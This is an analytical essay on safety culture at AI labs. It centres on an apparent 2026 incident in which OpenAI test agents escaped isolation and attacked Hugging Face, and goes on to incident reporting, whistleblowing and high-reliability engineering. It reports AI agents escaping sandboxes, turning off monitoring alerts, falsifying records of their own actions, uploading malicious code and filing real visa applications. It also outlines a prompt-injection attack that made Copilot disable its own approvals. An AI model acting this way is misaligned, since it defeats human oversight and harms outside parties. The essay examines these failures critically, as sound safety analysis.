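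OpenAI said the episode resembled others it had already disclosed. In the same statement, which CTech quoted, it said the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, or model behavior that departs from what developers intend. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company added that it was "past time" to define such a standard.

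The lack of a standard explains some uncertainty about what to publish, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI refused to answer two members of Congress who asked, after the Hugging Face attack, whether it knew of similar cases. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. European law requires companies like OpenAI to report serious incidents, while no US law required OpenAI to report this one. A company that wants to be open may still find reasons to wait when it is already being criticized, so a legal deadline is probably more reliable than a voluntary promise.

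On 16 September OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The company also introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model five days later. On 29 July it shut down a related version that it had missed. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These delays are better evidence of changed priorities than a new policy document, because the company lost time to its rivals.

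Under the most promising new rule, when the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt therefore counts in favor of stopping, which it did not on the night before Challenger's launch. The company also promised to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which would give its responders clearer authority to stop work.

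OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. In October it replayed the agents' recorded behavior through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after they left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is useful, but the replay was not a very demanding test, because OpenAI had expanded the system after studying this same behavior. Missed alarms were also only part of the problem in July. An alarm had worked on 27 June, and people had looked into it and carried on.

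The monitoring has two other problems. OpenAI found that the reasoning of its next model, Astra, reveals much less about possible misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did, according to Nolan. In October, the company disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts from a monitoring system. It had no "satisfying explanation" for this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

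OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed its models for catastrophic risks. But in September it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A strong safety culture should sometimes lead a company to hold back a finished product because of a test result, though outsiders can't tell how close the successor was to falling short too.

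In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups, including METR, "deep access" to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This should let it see problems as they develop instead of taking six days to reconstruct them afterwards. The access depends on OpenAI's consent, although the company says the arrangement also supports commitments it made in an accord with the White House.

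### Intrusions at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other frontier labs have had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

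Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In July an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had given the model internet access without cyber safeguards.

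The opening at Anthropic was a setup mistake that someone could have caught by checking the connection before the tests began, so a checklist would have helped more there. At OpenAI, the agents found their own way out, and the problem grew over several weeks in which staff had chances to stop it. A clear rule about halting would have helped more in that case.

The incidents also make it harder to blame one company's culture for the escapes themselves. At least four organizations with different leaders and habits let models under test reach systems they shouldn't have touched. After California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, a company spokesperson said the lawsuit singled OpenAI out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is a reasonable answer to the charge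 that only OpenAI has such accidents, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

### Accepted anomalies or a new hazard?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. On this view, OpenAI resembles NASA, which kept flying the space shuttle despite damaged O-rings and foam that broke off. OpenAI does resemble NASA in that it saw agents break its rules, fixed the immediate fault and resumed work before it understood the pattern.

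The closest match to normalization of deviance is the decision of 27 June, when people examined a departure from the rules and let it continue. But such judgments became precedents over years at NASA, while the whole sequence at OpenAI took six weeks, and nothing published shows that anyone relied on the June decision when the tests resumed in July. If the leaders didn't know about the message board, they can't have grown used to it, and the July restart looks more like the failure before Three Mile Island, when the lesson of Davis-Besse never reached the operators. But the evidence that they didn't know comes from OpenAI, and this account reflects better on its leaders than one in which they knew and went ahead.

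The other reading is that the hazard was too new for anyone to recognize. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and even one of the outside investigators called it "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It would be unfair to expect an on-call engineer in June to predict that 700 agents would organize an attack on another company.

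But the engineer only had to notice that agents meant to be isolated were not, in a test that relied on isolation because other safeguards were off. The general danger was also already known. In May, METR had published a study of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from isolated environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI had contributed information to that study. The scale of the July attack was new, but the warning signs were clear enough to justify stopping the test.

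The NASA comparison may fit better if escapes become routine. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the lawsuit (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested the allegations. These are cases the company reported, not confirmed attacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*), and a company that looks harder will find more of them. California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether staff are stopping small problems early or getting used to them.

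The new arrangements had their first known test in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. California's complaint, apparently describing the same episode, alleges that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If that is accurate, the decision took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models again while it strengthened containment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

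## What AI labs reward: speed, caution and speaking up

Nothing published about OpenAI's runaway test suggests that anyone let it continue in order to look brave. People who leave AI companies over safety mostly complain that work is rushed, and people can rush without liking danger. But some researchers admire colleagues who gamble successfully on expensive training runs, and people can also earn respect by warning about AI.

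### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He mainly criticized what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He said in an NPR interview (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026) that this had worked well for chatbots, but he thinks agents that act in the world need far more rigor and redundancy.

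*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, includes long extracts from an essay by Robinson, who wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster. Robinson writes that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and, as far as he knew, never met a colleague who had worked on airplane safety or on preventing reactor meltdowns.

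His remarks on temperament come closest to describing a status system. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that humility isn't natural for people "who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". If he is right, OpenAI's leaders made bold bets that succeeded, and they expect the next one to succeed too. But he doesn't say that staff admire one another for taking risks with safety. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes the essay's phrase "perpetual sprints", which describes production pressure rather than status.

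OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, The Indian Express reported. It had done both by then. The training pauses came after agents had escaped, which fits Robinson's picture of a company that discovers problems after they happen. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fits it less well, because the company found that problem before release.

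The essay also started an argument about whether iterative deployment had ever been sound. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, regretted helping to spread the phrase. He thought companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but that the term had become an excuse for releasing products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the approach a massive success, and said that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment is how people found that out. Brundage's distinction seems right, because companies learn little about a flaw they already know by releasing the product, though they may learn a lot about flaws they haven't found.

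Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, called the critique substantial and correct, and described Robinson as someone without fixed beliefs about AI wiping out humanity. That makes Robinson a useful witness, because it is hard to claim he joined the company expecting to be appalled. thezvi agreed with Robinson about OpenAI but thought airport-style safety would fall short for machines smarter than people.

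Jan Leike had made a similar complaint in May 2024, when he resigned as co-head of the OpenAI team that was meant to work out how to control such machines. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Anthropic hired him within weeks to do similar work. Anthropic has had its own critics. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026 and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

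### Whom the labs celebrate

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives them, offers more direct testimony about prestige. In September 2026 it began publishing video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One complaint in the interviews is that labs celebrate the people who build models more than those who urge caution.

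This is easy to believe, because preventing an accident doesn't produce a launch or customers the way building a new model does. But the sample leans toward people likely to feel this way. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented. When SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the project, Palisade had released 12 of 22 recorded interviews, and only one of those 12 people came from Anthropic. Members of a safety team may also underestimate how much their colleagues respect them. Asking model builders whom they look up to, or comparing promotions and pay across teams, would be a better test.

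Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved from the first to the second in May 2026 and resigned in September, in a post that accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. If he is right, a lab's staff can value caution highly and still move fast, because they have come to see winning the race as the cautious choice.

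In November, "multiple" employees at frontier labs told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and worried that those executives would put profit first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Axios had more than two dozen sources, but they were anonymous, and it is unclear how many employees said this.

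Celebrating the people who build powerful models is also different from celebrating danger. People at Fairchild who admired Bud Holland admired the dangerous flying itself, and filmed his steep turns. An AI researcher applauded for a capable model would presumably get the same applause if the model were safe.

### "YOLO" at the keyboard

The slang of AI work sounds more reckless. Coding agents normally ask permission before they edit a file or run a command. Answering each request is tedious, so many agents have a setting that approves everything in advance. The maker of the code editor Cursor called this setting "YOLO mode", for "you only live once", and Google's command-line agent has an option with the same name. Anthropic's version has the word "dangerously" in its name.

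An agent running with approvals off can misunderstand an instruction and delete a folder before anyone notices. It may also follow commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file, which is called prompt injection. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden text could make GitHub's Copilot edit its own settings so that it stopped asking for approval. The attacker could then run commands on the user's computer. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw.

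That December Rehberger published an essay, "The Normalization of Deviance in AI", using Diane Vaughan's term. He argued that vendors build products as if a model's output were reliable, although it varies unpredictably and attackers can steer it. Because no major disaster has followed, companies grow comfortable and remove more human checks. Some describe the danger in their own documentation but still sell the product.

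Rehberger's comparison is partly fair. Mistaking the lack of a serious attack for proof of security is much like NASA's reasoning about foam. But NASA had a written rule against shedding debris and came to accept violations of it. A vendor that ships an agent with a warning label may never have had a stricter standard, in which case the problem is that its standard was low from the start.

In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

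Anthropic thinks people stop checking each step and instead watch the whole job, stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and supervisors treat competent employees the same way. But the numbers would look the same if more went wrong once approvals were off. Interrupting also works only when a person sees the mistake in time, which may not happen if the mistake is deleting a database. Telling whether experienced users are skilled or merely comfortable would require comparing how much damage they and less experienced users suffer.

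None of this shows that programmers earn respect by switching off approvals. Nobody seems to have asked them whether they think better of colleagues who do it. The name is a joke about recklessness, but people joke about plenty of habits they don't admire. Most programmers also use these tools alone, with nobody to impress, so haste and boredom are likelier motives than showing off.

### "YOLO runs" and the admired gambler

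In model training, the slang has another meaning, and there is evidence that the practice it describes carries prestige. Researchers usually change one thing at a time in small experiments before committing to a large training run. In a "YOLO run", they change many things at once without testing each one first, and choose the settings by intuition. In a February 2024 post on X, Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, said he had several times seen someone make such a run work on the first or second try. He thought these people should get all the computer chips they wanted and be "protected like unicorns".

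A successful YOLO run is hard to fake, much like an ironworker's crossing of a beam. A poor researcher who tries one will probably waste a great deal of computing time, so success suggests rare skill, but colleagues may read too much into it. Suppose 50 equally able researchers try, each with a 1-in-5 chance of success per attempt. About 10 will succeed on the first try and another 8 on the second. Those 18 will look like geniuses to their colleagues, though they are no better than the other 32. Picking leaders this way would produce the confidence that Robinson describes.

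Wei admired a gamble with money and chips, and a run that failed in 2024 hurt nobody. His post is one person's opinion and doesn't mention skipping safety tests. But the habit could carry over to safety work. A researcher who has won respect by trusting intuition over step-by-step testing may find it harder to accept a slow, dull check on whether a model can escape. This is a guess, and no study seems to have tested it.

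### What speaking up costs

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by a company called Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. For 54% it had happened more than once. The question was broader than the headline that 82% stay quiet about safety, since a person who once let an inflated sales figure pass would also count.

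"AI workers" is also a loose category that could include people at small firms that build on other companies' models, so the 82% is not an estimate for frontier labs.

The 82% figure is not unusual either. In 2003 the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin reported interviews with 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Of these, 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The sample was small, but it suggests that most office workers have kept quiet about a concern at some point, so the 82% is weak evidence about AI in particular.

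Among people in Movchan's survey who stayed silent, 42% gave fear of an industry blacklist as a reason, and 40% gave fear of losing equity, the company shares that make up much of a researcher's pay.

The fear about equity has a basis in fact. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, refused to sign. OpenAI soon dropped the requirement and said it would not take anyone's vested shares. In June, 13 current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked for an end to such agreements, an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and no retaliation against people who go public after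 other routes have failed.

Companies and lawmakers have since granted some of this.

| Source | Whom it protects | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, 2024 | Its staff | An anonymous reporting line and no retaliation |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2024 | Its current and former staff | Anonymous reports of breaches of the policy; no contract that would discourage public safety warnings |
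| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents | No retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger to managers or officials; an anonymous channel with monthly updates |

The California law is the strongest of the three because a company can't rewrite it. But it defines covered employees narrowly, so an engineer on another team who notices agents passing notes may not be protected, though the state's general whistleblower law would still cover a report of illegal conduct. All three protect people who report a danger but don't give them the authority to stop a run.

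Confidentiality also limits what employees can say. In early October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. Press reports identified them as safety researchers. Achiam agreed that such researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but said the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging so drastic a step. OpenAI's account didn't make clear what kind it was, so colleagues can't tell whether the three were punished for a leak that any company would punish or for something closer to raising a warning. That uncertainty may keep people quiet even if the dismissals were justified.

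Some people stay silent because they care about safety. A 2024 report for the US State Department drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, including lab employees. Many of those with concerns expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. The reasoning is respectable, but it can justify silence indefinitely, because there is always a more important decision coming.

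Employees who stay at a lab to raise concerns from inside can change it only if somebody acts on what they say. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, an article in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), summarizes New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had known about the dangers when they joined, but many of them lost trust in their leaders. Some described managers who listened carefully, promised to change and then didn't.

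### When caution carries prestige

Caution has some public support within AI labs. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter had about 1,337 signatures by the time Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote about it in his newsletter. According to another newsletter, The Attack Surface, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines.

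Signing a letter that the boss has signed takes little courage, but the boss's signature also makes the letter good evidence that asking for a slowdown no longer marks a person as timid or disloyal. Senior model builders were saying similar things on their own. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reported that in September Aidan Clark, a research vice president at OpenAI, wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast.

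Safety researchers also have status. The labs compete to hire them, as Leike's move showed. Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, went the other way, from Anthropic to OpenAI. In December, Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections have a remarkable record of success, partly because companies fear that talented people will conclude they work for the bad guys. OpenAI's quick retreat over vested equity fits his argument.

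Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace on 12 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. The signers and executives say no company wants to slow down first, a trap like the one hockey players faced over helmets. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies overstate this problem and could simply stop on their own.

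Irving is right that they could stop, but it is less clear that stopping would help, because a company that stops alone loses its lead and its influence over the rest. Executives who believe in this trap should at least want someone outside the companies to have strong powers to stop them, and Anthropic's conduct fits poorly with that. Wiblin reports that it had been circulating a draft federal law under which the government could halt training only by persuading a court in Washington that catastrophe was imminent. Each order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose all power to stop a model. A company can reasonably fear a careless regulator, but this draft would make it hard for even a careful regulator to halt training.

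### Warning of catastrophe while building the machine

People who work on AI and say it may kill everyone are also saying that no job is more important than theirs. Critics suspect this is part of the appeal. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, describes an industry full of people convinced that their work will stop AI from killing everyone or make it save everyone. He thinks those who quit have noticed flaws in the reasoning that made them saviors.

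DeepMind's two scientific founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on AI safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI as a safer rival to DeepMind, and a group that thought OpenAI was unsafe left to start Anthropic. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, a journalist, calls this "a competitive safety thing". Concern about the danger gave each new group a flattering reason to enter the race.

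Mallaby offers a kinder explanation, that most people are both excited and frightened by technology and go ahead anyway. Yascha Mounk, interviewing him, recalled Geoffrey Hinton's view that even a scientist who worries about where a discovery leads cannot resist the thrill of making it. On that view, scientists would pursue the work even if no one admired them for it.

A cruder charge is that the warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind answered this in Palisade's interviews by telling viewers that they should certainly distrust her, since the lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment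 research at Anthropic, insisted that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. He added that the company had no plan for making a superintelligence safe, an admission that would be odd in an advertisement.

If the warnings were only advertising, we would expect people with nothing to sell to worry much less. The evidence is mixed. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent harm was 10%, based on 1,489 answers. But only about a tenth of the researchers contacted responded, and those who were worried may have been keener to reply. By contrast, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most are not, based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Serious worry evidently exists outside the labs, but it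 may well be more common inside them.

The sincerity of those giving warnings doesn't refute Alberto's point, since people can honestly believe a warning and also enjoy what it implies about them. People who resign can have the same mix of motives. Coxon's resignation post, his first ever, drew about 140 million views. But he also gave up part of the wealth he would have gained from Anthropic's coming stock-market listing, a greater sacrifice than anyone makes by signing a letter.

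After Robinson's essay appeared, a commenter on X proposed that everyone who publicly quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The idea is sensible, though it was meant as a jibe, because a researcher who has already sold enough shares to retire gives up far less by leaving than one whose shares have not vested.

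## Which lessons AI labs can use and which do not carry over

Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that people who use AI for high-risk work must function together with the AI as a high-reliability organization. AI labs have since had enough near misses to make this advice relevant in practice, but researchers disagree about how much of it a lab can follow. Older safety methods look most useful for the systems and people around a model, such as test environments, alarms and the staff who respond to them. They help much less with predicting what a new model will do.

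### The case for borrowing

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) look for causes common to the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design and added software to compensate. The software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software kept pushing the aircraft's nose down.

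| Cause of drift | Older example | What they see in AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Labs race one another, and the US races China |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made O-ring damage easier to accept | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy, or information lost between departments | Knowledge about the reactor never reached the people who needed it | Safety staff's concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
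| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Labs write, run and enforce their own tests |

The paper's evidence about the labs, mainly resignations, published policies and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, is much thinner than its evidence about the disasters. The paper admits that it has no "smoking gun" and that the same facts would fit labs that are learning under difficult conditions. It also draws on three organizations that all failed, so it can't show how often organizations under the same pressures avoid disaster.

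They do propose a useful test of whether labs are learning or drifting. Changes to a lab's safety policies should follow new safety information if it is learning, and rivals' moves if it is drifting. OpenAI's record is mixed. In April 2025 it gave itself the option of relaxing some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but after the July 2026 attack it tightened its rules for stopping tests.

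Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that its developers must invent safety from scratch. Their best precedent is "site reliability engineering", a practice from the technology industry itself. A team might promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If the team uses up those minutes, it delays new features. Managers agree to this rule in advance and can override it, but they have to explain why. The rule works partly because an outage costs the company money. When harm falls on someone else, Kroll and colleagues think, regulators may have to give companies a reason to follow such rules.

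They warn against treating culture as something a company can simply install. Appointing an official critic, for example, does little if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality. Allowing people to object also isn't enough unless the organization has agreed beforehand that certain objections will stop the work.

Most of the paper's technology examples come from outside frontier labs, such as a Meta executive's conference room named "Only Good News". The paper also excludes risk "from AI" itself, which now looks too narrow. The mistakes people made at OpenAI in July were familiar, but some of the agents also falsified records of their own actions, which faulty hardware such as the space shuttle Challenger's O-rings could not do.

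### Why borrowed practices may turn into rituals

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he explains that such work requires engineers to know exactly what the device must do and in what conditions, predict its performance from its parts, and test whether the measurements match the predictions.

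Byrnes thinks an AI able to found and run a company would meet none of these requirements, because nobody could write down in advance what it should do each day. He still thinks labs need this kind of engineering, though nobody yet knows how to apply it to such an AI. The AI will have to behave well the first time it has a chance to seize power, without a practice run, and he knows of no other approach that gives a new machine much chance of working the first time.

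One commenter replied that engineers can specify the outcomes a system should avoid instead of everything it should do. Byrnes had already argued that nobody can guarantee even "don't break the law". His argument is persuasive for an AI that runs a company, but engineers can enforce much of a narrower rule, such as "agents in this test must not reach the internet", from outside the model.

In the LessWrong post *High reliability orgs and AI companies*, Raemon noted that aircraft carriers and hospitals repeat similar tasks and often find out quickly when they get one wrong, while researchers are usually doing something new. A commenter predicted that labs would import expensive practices that didn't fit, follow them for show, and then get used to breaking them. The commenter would still keep honest reporting and the airline training that helps junior crew speak up. The prediction is plausible,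 since Transocean's daily safety cards became a ritual even in offshore drilling, which people understood well.

In a follow-up, *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, Raemon argued that everyone with power at a lab, including its leading engineers, must see being ready to stop as a primary part of the job. Employees who don't believe in the danger will probably look for ways around the precautions. The risk researcher David Manheim similarly argues that a safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which AI developers don't have. He adds that safety cultures in other industries grow around routines such as checklists and drills, which don't suit most AI risks.

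*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead the work, and that nothing has produced a consensus like the one after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, since they may reveal which policies won't work. The works on domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic. One borrowed the principle that developers must show their risks are below a set limit, so the burden is to prove safety, as in the navy's submarine program.

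### How AI work differs from running reactors and rigs

Unlike ironworkers and oil crews, who risk their own lives, AI researchers mostly put other people at risk. Manheim thinks people pay more attention to dangers they face themselves. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. None went through, but State Department staff had to deal with them.

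Other industries also set limits on the risk they will accept. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer estimates that the highest risk routinely accepted from a single source is very roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of one death. The engineer, who favors a ban on superintelligence, knew of no major lab that had published an estimate of the danger remaining after its precautions. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework says the company estimates the severity and probability of some severe harms, but gives no figures.

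Experience with one model is also a limited guide to the next. A reactor operator can study decades of records from similar plants, while a lab may release a model with new abilities every few months. Byrnes compares this to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a dry indoor track, whose makers still know little about how it would handle fast driving in cold rain.

Some failures may give no warning. The engineer at MIRI, a nonprofit research institute, distinguishes evident failures, like a flat tire, from hidden ones, like a flat spare. If a lab trains a model to pass tests for deception, the model may become honest, or it may just get better at passing the tests, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

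Electric utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so they lost little by teaching one another, whereas AI labs compete for the same customers and staff. Hatz cites a model of such races in which investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner.

### Confidential incident reporting

Aviation's reporting system works because pilots can admit mistakes to an agency that won't punish them. *Beyond Training* (2026) says the system also depends on airlines, regulators and crash investigators belonging to separate organizations. Otherwise, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicize them. Public databases of AI incidents have no comparable investigators, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

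The main legal duties fall on companies. In California, these duties come from SB 53, a frontier AI law that also protects some whistleblowers. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Injury or death after a model's weights are stolen or the developer loses control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure, and serious security breaches |
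| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency office | The EU's AI Office |

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research institute GovAI. Most of the law's categories require an injury or worse, so the state won't hear about many near misses. An aviation agency with a similar rule would learn mainly from crashes. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack, but GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sensibly makes coverage of near misses a separate criterion for judging a reporting system.

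The US government began to act in October 2026. According to Hoefer, its new AI task force put a defense official in charge of designing the process for disclosing incidents and told developers to disclose them immediately. Three agencies then published voluntary advice on handling incidents.

OpenAI's scheme lets any employee flag unexpected model behaviour. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A case like the July attack would probably be complex, so the most important reports could take the longest.

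None of this gives engineers a neutral outsider, like the one pilots have, who will hear about a near miss without treating it as an accusation. SB 53 requires large developers to tell their directors about anonymous internal reports at least quarterly, but the law focuses on catastrophic dangers, so a worrying but ordinary lapse may not qualify. Confidentiality would also be harder to provide than in aviation, because there are so few frontier labs that the details of an escape could easily identify the company.

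AI labs would have many incidents to report. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models got around monitors or safeguards. Most were not public, and none was known to have caused tangible harm. Rules for large developers would still miss some dangers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

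### Stop authority independent of product teams

In the navy's submarine program, officials who aren't responsible for the delivery date can block certification. Barkett and colleagues want the same for AI, so that managers trying to release a model can't overrule safety staff who decide to delay it. They also want written replies to safety objections and separate proof that each new model is safe.

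AI labs are well placed to adopt the practice of stopping a test when something goes wrong. Stopping a test doesn't endanger anyone the way shutting off an aircraft's engines in flight would, although halting a training run can be expensive. People also don't have to understand why a model escaped before they turn it off.

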